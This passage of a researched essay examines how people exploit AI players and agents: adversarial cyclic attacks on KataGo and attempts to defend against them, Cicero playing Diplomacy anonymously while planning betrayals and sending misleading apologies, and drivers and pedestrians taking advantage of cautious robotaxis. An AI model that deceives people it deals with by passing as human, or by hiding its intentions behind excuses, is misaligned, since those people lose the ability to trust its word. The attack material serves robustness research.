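Yet the adversary was bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and reached a beginner's rank. So a novice could beat the adversary and the adversary could beat KataGo, even though KataGo could beat any novice.

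Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and another of the researchers, learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games, then used it without computer help during play. Like the adversary, the human player sets up an inside group for the program to surround, surrounds the resulting ring, and makes its capture certain before the program defends. The player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

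Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest available on the server. According to *Human games*, a page on the research team's website, the attack also succeeded in the game Pelrine lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent.

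The human attacker, Pelrine, did better than the adversary against Leela Zero, another very strong Go program. The adversary had trained only against KataGo and won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. Pelrine won six of nine, though Leela Zero was looking ahead less in those games. A person who understands the idea behind an attack can adjust it to a new program, and other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several top Go programs.

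### Three defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games against the new versions, and it lost all 50 against one from May 2023. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

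Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025). For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to resist each new attack before the adversary looked for the next. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks assess the board from small patches, which might explain why they misjudge large loops.

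In each case, the researchers then trained a new attacker against the defended program:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defended program examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions (December 2023 version) | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the attacks differed and so did how far the programs looked ahead. The 91% came from a new attack that did not involve loops. The attacker led KataGo to give up two stones needlessly in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from capturing one back, which revived a dead group of the attacker's stones. This attack worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead, but cyclic attacks still worked. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation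 FAR.AI, reports that one cyclic attack won 65% of games when KataGo considered 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it considered 65,536.

The nine rounds of training gave more protection than the 81% suggests, since that attacker's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. But a different attacker, the last one from the nine rounds, still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536. All the attackers in the nine rounds used variants of the cyclic attack. To a person the variants look much the same and are about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against some of them did not reliably protect it against others.

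The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause of the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training process instead. A program that learns only by playing against itself may rarely encounter the positions it evaluates badly. They don't rule out that a much larger transformer would do better.

The attackers behind the 91% and 81% figures needed about 6% and less than 5%, respectively, of the computing power used to train their targets. Learning to resist a known attack took even less computing power than finding one. Over the nine rounds, the search for attacks used 18 times as much as the defence against them. Defence is still difficult because the program has to prepare for attacks that nobody has found yet.

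For this reason, a defence that works against old attacks may not work against new ones. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In a test based on 24 of the original adversary's games, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70.4% to 23.9%. The network is clearly better at recognising familiar loops, but Ju and colleagues did not test it against a new attacker trained to beat it, and the earlier defences failed that test.

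KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. The announcement doesn't mention cyclic attacks, and better play in ordinary fights doesn't necessarily protect the program against them. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu said that strong Go programs were "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

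In ordinary play, even the best human players still need a handicap against KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which Shin, the world's strongest player, received a two-stone head start and extra time. Shin won 2–1, apparently without using a cyclic attack. Pelrine had beaten a KataGo-based bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. The matches used different versions of KataGo, but the contrast suggests how much exploiting a known weakness can help a player.

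### Conditions that favoured the opponent

The three contests differed in how much the program could change and how thoroughly its opponents could search:

| | Libratus | OpenAI Five | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Repaired every night | Frozen | Frozen while the adversary trained |
| Room to search | 120,000 hands in 20 days | 7,257 games in three days | As many games as the researchers could afford to run |
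| Shared findings | Four professionals studying together | Public streams and a catalogue of weaknesses | Published game records |
| Access to the program | Play only | Play only | A copy to question at will |
| Result for the opponents | Clear defeat | 0.6% of games won | 97% of games won |

OpenAI Five's opponents rarely won, even though its policy was frozen. Access to a copy of the program and a practically unlimited number of tries seem to have mattered more than this. The table can't establish that, because the games and programs also differed, but some of the Go results compare conditions within a single game.

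The adversary won 97% of its games against the program it had trained on and 6% or less against two others. Having a copy of the exact opponent therefore helped a lot, although some of the gap may reflect other differences between the programs. The number of tries also mattered, because the adversary struggled against versions of KataGo that looked ahead for about the first 90% of its training. Human players who had gone that long with so little success would probably have given up. People had practiced against KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their team did.

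The outcome also depends on which side adapted last. The adversary that had beaten KataGo almost every time became harmless once KataGo had practised against its attack, then became dangerous again after more training of its own. Libratus was repaired every night, so the professionals had to find a weakness and profit from it before the next repair. They also had no copy of the program to test ideas on in private. Brown and Sandholm chose not to release the code because people play poker for money.

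Sharing helps opponents most after someone has found a weakness that is hard to discover. The adversary needed a great deal of computing power to find the cyclic attack, but Pelrine could learn it from game records. Once a weakness is public, the difficulty of finding it no longer protects the program, and every unrepaired copy is at risk. However, shared findings can also lead to quicker repairs if the program's owner sees them, as happened in the poker match.

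None of these contests measures the label effect, because none had a comparison group of players who believed they were facing people. Poker professionals study their human rivals too, so the four might have spent their evenings studying the day's hands anyway. Many of the Dota 2 players had come to beat a famous program. The adversary in Go had no beliefs about whether its opponent was a machine, so its wins show how exploitable KataGo was but not how people react to machines. Pelrine chose his strategy because he knew about a particular flaw, which is much more than knowing that the opponent is a program.

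People more likely put in this effort because they expected a program to repeat its mistakes than because they had little concern for machines. Low concern should make no difference when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in the guessing game. To find out how much the machine label adds, an organiser could truthfully tell some poker players that their opponent is Libratus and others that it is equally likely to be Libratus or a professional. If the first group tried more unusual bets from the first hands, before either group had seen much of the opponent's play, the label would be the likely cause.

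## Diplomacy games with a hidden AI player

Libratus and KataGo could win without anyone's help, but Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which hardly anyone gets far without allies. People who recognise a machine can therefore refuse to work with it or attack it together, as well as look for its mistakes.

Each of the seven players commands the armies and fleets of one European power and tries to capture supply centres, which are 34 of the regions on the map. Before each move the players negotiate privately in pairs, then everyone submits orders at the same time. Equal forces block each other, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, often a neighbour's, but promises of support are not binding. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Otherwise, under a common scoring system, the players share the points in proportion to the squares of their centre counts. The average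 share is one seventh, or 14.3%.

### Cicero's anonymous league games

Meta's Cicero was the first program to play the full game, including the conversation, at the level of strong human players. A language model wrote its messages and a planning program chose its moves. It played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

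The players could not see each other's usernames. The website had a general notice about AI research, but the researchers did not tell players which games included Cicero until the study was over. No in-game message suggested that anyone thought they were playing with an AI, but one player mentioned a suspicion in a chat afterwards. Negotiations lasted five minutes a turn, and the researchers suspect that this time pressure kept Cicero's occasional odd messages from revealing that it was an AI.

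According to the paper's supplementary materials, the researchers kept Cicero's identity secret because they wanted to see whether it could pass as a person and thought that disclosure would make a fair evaluation harder. They expected players to try to identify the program and then favour it or shun it, particularly in a study that compared people with AI. They had some evidence for this from earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy that allows no conversation. A number of players said afterwards that they had tried to find the program so they could attack it, though often they could not tell it from the other players.

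That failure matters a great deal. Suppose six people know that one of the other players is a program, and each attacks the player they suspect. If they guess at random, each has a one-in-six chance of picking the program, so it faces one attacker on average. Each person faces an average of 0.83, only slightly fewer. If all six recognise the program, it faces six attackers.

A 200-game tournament without conversation was held in January 2022. A Cicero co-author wrote in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog that the players knew each game contained one bot but not which player it was. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that two versions of the team's program, Diplodocus, still achieved the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

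With more practice, the other players might have identified the bot. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus opened as a naval power when it played Germany, which people traditionally play with armies. Anyone who knew about this opening could have used it to pick out the bot.

### How anonymity entered the algorithm

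A Diplomacy program has to play in a way that people can cooperate with. An order to support a neighbour's move fails unless it matches the move exactly, so two players with sensible but different plans can be useless to each other. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reported two bots that each did poorly among players with unfamiliar conventions. A program that had learned only by playing against itself scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier bot based on human games, and a single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of that program.

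Cicero therefore used a planning method called piKL, which balances gain against resemblance to human play:

probability of a move ∝ (probability that a person would choose it) × exp(value ÷ λ)

The value of a move is the share of the final score it is expected to bring. When λ (lambda) is large, the last factor is close to 1 for every move, so the policy stays near human habits. A small λ greatly magnifies even slight differences in value, so the policy in effect chooses the move with the highest value.

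In an invented example, Cicero has promised to leave a neighbour's border alone and can either keep the promise or attack. People in its position keep such a promise 90% of the time. Keeping it is worth 0.20 of the final score, and attacking is worth 0.25.

| λ | exp(0.05 ÷ λ), the boost to attacking | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 12% |
| 0.03 | 5.3 | 37% |
| 0.003 | 17 million | almost 100% |

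In the middle row, for example, keeping the promise has a weight of 0.9 and attacking has a weight of 0.1 × 5.3 = 0.53. The probability of attacking is therefore 0.53 ÷ 1.43, or 37%.

Cicero predicted how each player would act by drawing λ from a range, roughly 0.001 to 0.3 before some adjustments. It modelled itself the same way, because the other players would not know what type of player it was. But it then chose its own move with a λ of 0.003, which made it close to a pure maximiser. The plan therefore relied on opponents believing that Cicero might play from habit.

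Extending the example shows how this belief affects the outcome. Suppose the neighbour can guard the border, gaining 0.05 if an attack comes and losing 0.10 if none does. Guarding is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above two thirds. A neighbour who thinks the three values of λ in the table are equally likely puts the chance at about 50% and leaves the border open, so Cicero gets its 0.25. A neighbour who knows that λ is 0.003 will guard the border. If an attack on a guarded border is worth only 0.15 to Cicero, it would have done better to keep its word.

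Once identified, Cicero could improve on both by being less predictable. If it attacked at random 60% of the time, guarding would still not be worthwhile, and Cicero would average 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.23.

A Cicero researcher gave much the same explanation in an online discussion. In an anonymous game with a large pool of players, people can reasonably assume that anyone they betray might retaliate, and Cicero benefits from that assumption without having to retaliate itself. If everyone knew which player was the bot, the researcher wrote, the algorithm should assume that they also know its true λ, and it would then play a much more mixed and less exploitable policy.

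Mowshowitz, in *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022), calls the hidden bots free riders. Human players make betrayal risky by using their armies for revenge, and a bot that passes for human gets the same protection without taking revenge itself. This works best while bots are rare. If people retaliate 80% of the time and bots never do, a person who betrays a random player in a game with five other people and one bot has a 67% chance of facing retaliation. With two other people and four bots, the chance drops to 27%, which makes every player, human or bot, a more tempting target.

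### One person against six known copies

Meta's demonstration of Cicero included a game in which the AI was not anonymous. In a video with commentary, a human played Russia, knowing that Cicero controlled all six other powers. The player got into serious trouble early but recovered and won.

Mowshowitz places the turning point around the spring of 1904 in the game's calendar, about three years in. Until then the player had behaved much as one would among people, but now he began to ask what a bot would do. The bots sometimes threatened to hand their supply centres to a rival in revenge for a betrayal, but they rarely retaliated much, so he could take tactical openings without worrying about later reprisals.

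Players could also exploit the way Cicero sent messages. The researchers had trained it to write messages that matched its current plan, and separate filters blocked messages that would damage its position. Zijlstra says that when Cicero planned to betray someone, the filters often rejected every honest message, so it sent nothing. It also sometimes went silent after an ally turned down its proposal. A player who knew this could ask Cicero about its plans every turn and treat silence as a warning.

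In the demonstration, Austria, one of the bots, failed to answer a message. The player took the silence as a sign of an attack and broke their agreement to keep troops out of a border region. Mowshowitz thought the player was mistaken, since a bot has no reason to stop talking whatever it intends, and attributed the silence to a bug. Zijlstra's later account makes the player's suspicion look more reasonable, although it can't show what Austria was planning.

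When Cicero had merely disappointed an ally, it often resumed the conversation by apologising for not having seen the message in time. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player. People make the same excuse, but it should stop working altogether once players know they are dealing with a program that never misses a message.

The demonstration is weak evidence of how exploitable Cicero was. It was a single game, and Mowshowitz credits part of the recovery to luck, including one bot's well-timed attack on another. Cicero's designers also hadn't intended it to play against people who knew it was a machine. The author who replied to Mowshowitz says expert players rated its tactics far more highly than Mowshowitz did.

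*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier, more systematic test of known bots, which invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in three bots. The experts played 35 games without conversation against each bot, facing six copies of it in every game. They averaged 39.1% against the oldest bot and 22.5% against an improved one, both above the 14.3% that an equal player would get. Against SearchBot, which also looked ahead before moving, they averaged 5.7%.

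With each power, the experts faced SearchBot last, after five games against each of the other bots, so a lack of practice with that power doesn't explain their low score. SearchBot had also done well in anonymous games, scoring 26.6% against people on a Diplomacy website. It still did well when its opponents knew they were facing a bot, at least when it had six seats. Six copies of a program share the same conventions, which puts a lone human at a disadvantage even if the copies aren't trying to cooperate.

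Automated search found more weaknesses than human players did, as it had in Go. Gray and colleagues trained a program against a faster but weaker imitation of SearchBot, and the trained program scored at least 42%. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, top players of a two-player variant had unlimited practice against the paper's program before the official games, but it won 87% of the points. Another program, trained to exploit that one, won about 86% of games against its strongest version.

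### Games in which people guessed who was an AI

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games of full Diplomacy in which people knew that an AI was playing but not which powers it controlled. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. Players guessed which opponents were AI, marked their own messages as truthful or not, and flagged received messages they thought were lies.

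The paper concludes that people could reliably, though not perfectly, identify Cicero. It measures this with the F-score, which combines the share of "AI" guesses that were right with the share of AIs that players found. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end.

These numbers are less impressive than they look because Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so about two thirds of a typical person's opponents were AI. Flipping a coin for each opponent would score about 0.57, and always answering "AI" would score about 0.8. Players may simply have realised during a game that most of the others were bots. But those who had faced Cicero before scored higher than newcomers, which suggests either some skill at spotting it or a better idea of how many bots to expect.

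People's treatment of Cicero is better evidence that they noticed a difference:

| Sender and recipient | Messages the sender marked as lies | Messages the recipient thought were lies | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5.3% | – | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | – | 14.4% | 0.76% | 10.9% |

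The first column divides lies by the number of messages sent to each kind of recipient. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to other people. This exaggerates the contrast, because people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Per message, they still lied to Cicero more than two and a half times as often. The researchers suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges, a weakness the player in the demonstration game also exploited.

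People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, yet it broke its commitments about half as often as they did. The comparison is rough because the software that detected broken commitments was wrong about half the time when it flagged one. It compared specific promised moves with the orders a player submitted, so it could miss a false offer of an alliance and would not count a plan that Cicero kept quiet about. People were also poor at spotting lies by other people. They admitted to telling one another 45 lies, and the recipients caught five.

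Cicero's suggestions changed people's moves about half as often as suggestions from other people did. Players may have discounted suggestions they suspected came from a machine, or Cicero's suggestions may have been less convincing. The researchers did not randomly tell some players which powers were AI, so they cannot separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of how Cicero wrote and played.

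Despite this, a copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, compared with about 14 expected if every seat had been equally likely to win. Cicero also ended with more supply centres than people did with all seven powers, although the difference was small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

Tactical skill explains much of how well Cicero plays. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, the researchers varied what some of the copies could say. The most useful form of communication gained a copy only 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, a difference that was not statistically significant. Playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8. Cicero apparently did not need to be persuasive to play well, at least against copies of itself, which could already predict each other's moves.

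The seating also helped, because every game included three to five copies of Cicero, so people never faced a single machine that they could all gang up on. Four people would have faced three copies, or two people would have faced five. The result therefore provides little evidence about a lone agent whose opponents can all join forces against it, which was the situation Cicero's designers feared.

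These games only partly support the fear that detection ruins a bot's performance. People who suspected they were dealing with Cicero seem to have lied to it more, trusted it less and cooperated with it less as a result, but it was strong enough to win anyway. Diplodocus won against six people who knew a bot was present but had trouble identifying it. None of these studies put one openly identified bot at a table with six people, where the kind of exclusion seen in three-player bargaining could do the most damage.

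Organisers could test how being identified affects a bot's score without deceiving the players. They could tell everyone that each game contains one bot, reveal which player it is in a randomly chosen half of the games, and leave its policy unchanged. The difference in score between the two halves would measure how much being identified lowers the bot's score. A third group of games, with a bot that uses a more mixed policy because it expects to be identified, would show how much of that loss can be recovered.

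### AlphaStar and newer language-model players

In 2019, before Cicero, DeepMind tested AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, by entering it anonymously in ranked online matches. It placed above 99.8% of players. The matches were one-on-one, so nobody could recruit allies against it. Anonymity mainly kept opponents from choosing strategies designed to beat AlphaStar or playing it repeatedly to look for mistakes.

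Hiding a program's identity doesn't remove its other advantages. Critics of an earlier version of AlphaStar complained that it could see and do things that a person with a screen and mouse could not. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Meta AI announces Cicero* (2022) notes that the later version viewed the game through a camera and could take at most 22 actions every five seconds. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post replied that this was still very fast by human standards, particularly for a player that never misclicks.

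More recent Diplomacy research has concentrated on games between programs. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets language models play the full game, including conversation, without special training. *DipLLM* (2025) tested a specially trained language model in games without conversation, where one program faced six copies of another. These experiments can compare the models' strength, but they don't show how people treat a player they suspect is a machine, which they may lie to or attack for reasons that programs do not have.

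## Drivers and pedestrians facing self-driving cars

A self-driving taxi has sensors on its roof, so it is much easier to identify than Cicero was for opponents who had to work out which player was the machine. People on the street also know that the taxi tries very hard not to hit them, which is the most useful thing to know about its policy.

### A game of chicken at the kerb

Suppose a pedestrian and a car are about to reach the same point in the road, and each can go or yield. The table shows how many seconds each loses, with the pedestrian's loss first. The figures are invented, and a collision counts as 1,000 lost seconds.

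| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, 5 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is the game of chicken, which also appeared in the cooperation experiments. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side does best by going while the other yields.

Let p be the chance that the car goes. A pedestrian who goes loses 1,000p seconds on average, and one who yields loses 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p. Going is therefore better only if p is below 3/998, or about 0.3%. If one driver in a hundred fails to stop, the pedestrian does better to yield. If the car always yields, the pedestrian should always go, and the car loses five seconds every time it meets a pedestrian who knows that it will yield.

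According to *Elements of Game Theory* (2015), a player in the game of chicken who convincingly commits to not swerving beats any rational opponent. A cautious self-driving car is committed to yielding. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018), summarised in the blog post *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), uses game theory to predict how this would affect city streets. Pedestrians today usually yield even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is neither, so they can cross in front of it wherever it has room to brake. Millard-Ball expected such cars to be slow in dense city centres, and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. These predictions came from a thought experiment.

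The prediction would hold even if people cared as much about machines as about humans, because they would also go first against a human driver known always to yield. Weaker guilt towards machines could add to the effect, but labelling a car as self-driving matters mainly because it changes what people expect the car to do.

### Experiments with cars that yield

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), 55 people played an online game in which they met a self-driving car at a one-lane bridge 20 times. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

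For 18 of the drivers, the car always backed off if they drove onto the bridge out of turn. Sixteen took advantage of this, all of them more than once. They knew they were taking advantage, since only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair, while 91% said the car's was.

The other 37 people faced a car that retaliated when forced back by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round, which held their reward for that round to about two cents. Forcing the car back gained them roughly two cents and then cost them at least eight. Of the 31 who tried it, 14 never did it again.

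Cooper and colleagues chose this punishment by looking for the policy that earns the car the most while capping what a best-responding opponent can earn. Blocking the bridge forever would have been harsher but would also have left the car stuck. The car honked when someone forced it back and throughout the punishment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay.

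The experiment shows that, when nobody can get hurt, people learn to exploit a car that always yields. It doesn't show that they do so because the car is a machine, since nobody played against a car described as human-driven.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, used a real vehicle that did not always yield. Their 27 participants each crossed its path 20 times, after reading that it would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first. The car followed a model called Sequential Chicken, in which both sides repeatedly choose to move fast or slow as they approach each other. Each side becomes more likely to slow down as the distance shrinks, but there is always some chance that it won't, so neither can count on the other to yield.

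The researchers recorded 572 moments at which the car and the pedestrian were on course to collide. The pedestrian went on to pass first in 57% of these cases and the car in 43%. This near-even split is a poor measure of how well the car's policy works, because the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further back after each loss. Pedestrians became steadily more likely to give way as they got closer, much as the model predicts.

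The pedestrians behaved as if a collision were only about as bad as a three-second delay. This is less surprising given that the car moved at 0.2 metres per second, participants had to take tiny steps, and a safety operator on board could cut the power. The operator made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved all said that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. Soni and Fox also suggest that people may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss. If so, a car could discourage pedestrians from pushing in by coming unpleasantly close, without really threatening to hit them.

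*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026) found that people in a driving simulator drove differently depending on whether a self-driving car yielded, refused to yield or responded to what they did. Because all three cars were self-driving, the differences were reactions to how the cars behaved.

Measuring the label effect on a road requires cars that drive alike but look different. One way is to have a person secretly drive a car that seems to be driving itself. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a Dutch experiment that used this method, from which the researchers concluded that drivers may exploit self-driving cars by merging abruptly in front of them. Other researchers disputed this and argued that drivers respond to how much they trust the technology, not to how the car drives. If they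 are right, the label matters more, because drivers already trust or distrust the technology when they recognise the car. The meta-analysis mentioned earlier, which found slightly less cooperative driving towards autonomous vehicles, also suggests a modest effect.

### What people do in real traffic

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched recordings made by cars from the robotaxi company Waymo. They found 706 cases of a human driver changing lanes in front of a Waymo car and 3,172 of a human driver changing lanes in front of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven one. The difference was almost as large among cases with similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres).

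The chicken model predicts this, but there are other explanations. Waymo's cars leave more space ahead, so drivers can pull in where they otherwise couldn't. Drivers also cut in at higher speeds in front of a Waymo. Alhuraish and colleagues think this may mean the drivers expected it to give way. However, in 91% of these cut-ins the other car was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not shrinking. A short gap is much less dangerous when the car in front is pulling away.

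The researchers also suggest that drivers may accept shorter gaps because they correctly judge the car to be predictable, without meaning to take advantage of it. Studies of car-following fit this explanation. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* reports that people also follow self-driving cars more closely than human-driven ones, even though a following driver gains nothing from the car's tendency to yield.

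Some drivers say openly that they exploit self-driving cars' readiness to stop. In a TikTok video reported by InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, an Austin woman said she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop. This is one person's account, and nobody has measured how common the behavior is.

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen found a different problem when they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. In one video, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), a family of four is waiting to cross a residential street. The car slows and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When they start to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement.

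The family was trying to let the car go first. The videos show that a cautious car can waste time even when nobody is taking advantage of it, but they can't show how often this happens, because enthusiasts filmed and uploaded them. Brown has also written in The Conversation that the cars tend to stop in the road whenever they detect a problem. Human drivers signal their intentions by speeding up or slowing down, and in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) he says computers still struggle with this.

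Some people act out of hostility rather than to save time. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV driver who cut off a Waymo, waited for it to stop and then reversed into it twice. Cutting in might have saved the driver some time, but ramming the car gained nothing. Such behaviour suggests a negative α, or spite, in the formula from the first section. Protesters who block robotaxis to make a political point aren't trying to save time either. More assertive driving by robotaxis might stop people from cutting in, but it gives vandals and protesters no reason to stop and could make them angrier.

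### Waymo's more assertive cars

By late 2025 people in San Francisco had noticed that Waymos were driving less politely. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes two of them weaving through a tunnel and another that accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had cleared its front bumper. Police stopped one for an illegal U-turn. The cars had also learned to cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive".

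Ludwick said Waymo made the change because overly passive cars disrupt traffic and the company could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without it. He did not say that people had been exploiting the cars, so the change may have had more to do with the kind of hesitation that Brown and colleagues filmed.

The change also only partly removes the incentive to push in. A car that sets off promptly when its turn comes gives others fewer openings. But if it still brakes for anyone who steps out in front of it, p is still close to zero for a pedestrian who does so. Researchers could check whether drivers have adapted by repeating the measurement of gaps with recordings from before and after the change.

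Waymo has not published a before-and-after safety comparison, but its running totals allow a rough one. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 170 million miles. Waymo (2026) gave the same figure after 220 million miles, at the end of March 2026, and a later update gave it again after 270 million, at the end of June. At that pace, the cars drove the last 100 million miles in roughly the first half of 2026, after the change. If the human crash rate stayed constant, the reduction over those miles alone would be between about 80% and 84%, allowing for rounding.

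For the years before the change, the best independent estimate is very similar. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, though in San Francisco the second figure was only 35%.

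There is no sign that assertive driving has led to more injuries per mile, but the comparison is crude. The two sources count crashes differently, and other software improvements or a different mix of roads could have hidden an increase. Crash counts also leave out near misses. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

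Waymo has since run into trouble with regulators, though it is unclear whether its more assertive driving style was a cause. In November 2026 California banned its cars from freeways. The state cited Waymos that kept entering construction zones and one that had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) attributes the recall that followed to problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. The cars seem to have misread unusual situations, although a more assertive car might also be more likely to try to pass the police.

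### Traffic law, cameras and the fear of injury

Sceptics of Millard-Ball's prediction can reply that people won't step in front of a moving car just because it will probably stop, and that traffic law and the car's cameras will deter those who might.

The evidence is best for fear of injury. Drivers left short gaps in front of Waymos more often than in front of human drivers, but very short ones less often, with 9.1% of the gaps under five metres compared with 14.4% for human drivers. The three pedestrians who tested the safety operator said they would have been more careful without one. In the bridge game, where only money was at stake, almost everyone pushed in. Fear seems to limit how far people go, but it doesn't stop them from taking smaller advantages, and when they do, the car usually loses time. Drivers have the most to gain by going out of turn at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes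 Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of 56.7 million Waymo miles in which crashes with other vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction of any crash type.

Traffic law looks like a weaker restraint. The players in the bridge game broke a right-of-way rule that they understood, though they faced no penalty for it, and the Austin driver was happy to describe her habit in public. Millard-Ball suggests that cities might have to add fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalkers to keep traffic moving. In some places pedestrians also have the legal right of way, so someone who now walks onto a crossing without waiting for the car to stop may be using a right that was too dangerous to rely on before.

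None of these studies varied whether people thought the car was recording them. Drivers still cut in closely in front of Waymos, which carry cameras, but the police would rarely act on a short gap.

Human-driven traffic may protect self-driving cars more than any of these. Someone crossing a wide street has to be sure that every approaching car will stop. If the two types are randomly mixed, the chance that three approaching cars are all self-driving is 0.1% when one car in ten is self-driving and 73% when nine in ten are. Millard-Ball's prediction was about cities where self-driving cars are the norm, so the absence of gridlock in today's robotaxi cities doesn't refute it.

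## Company reports, job applications and papers written for machine readers

Drivers who cut in front of a robotaxi are guessing how it will react. People make similar guesses when they know a program will judge a document or a record of their behaviour. They can add what they think it rewards and remove what they think it penalises.

### When it pays to change a score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Contestant has features x and can change them to x′ at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection is worth −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. If the rule would reject x, Contestant finds the lowest-cost x′ that it accepts and makes the change if the cost is less than 2. Jury tries to make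 the decision that is right for the original x.

Their example is a school that considers how many books applicants' parents own, because children from homes with many books tend to do better. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books nobody will read.

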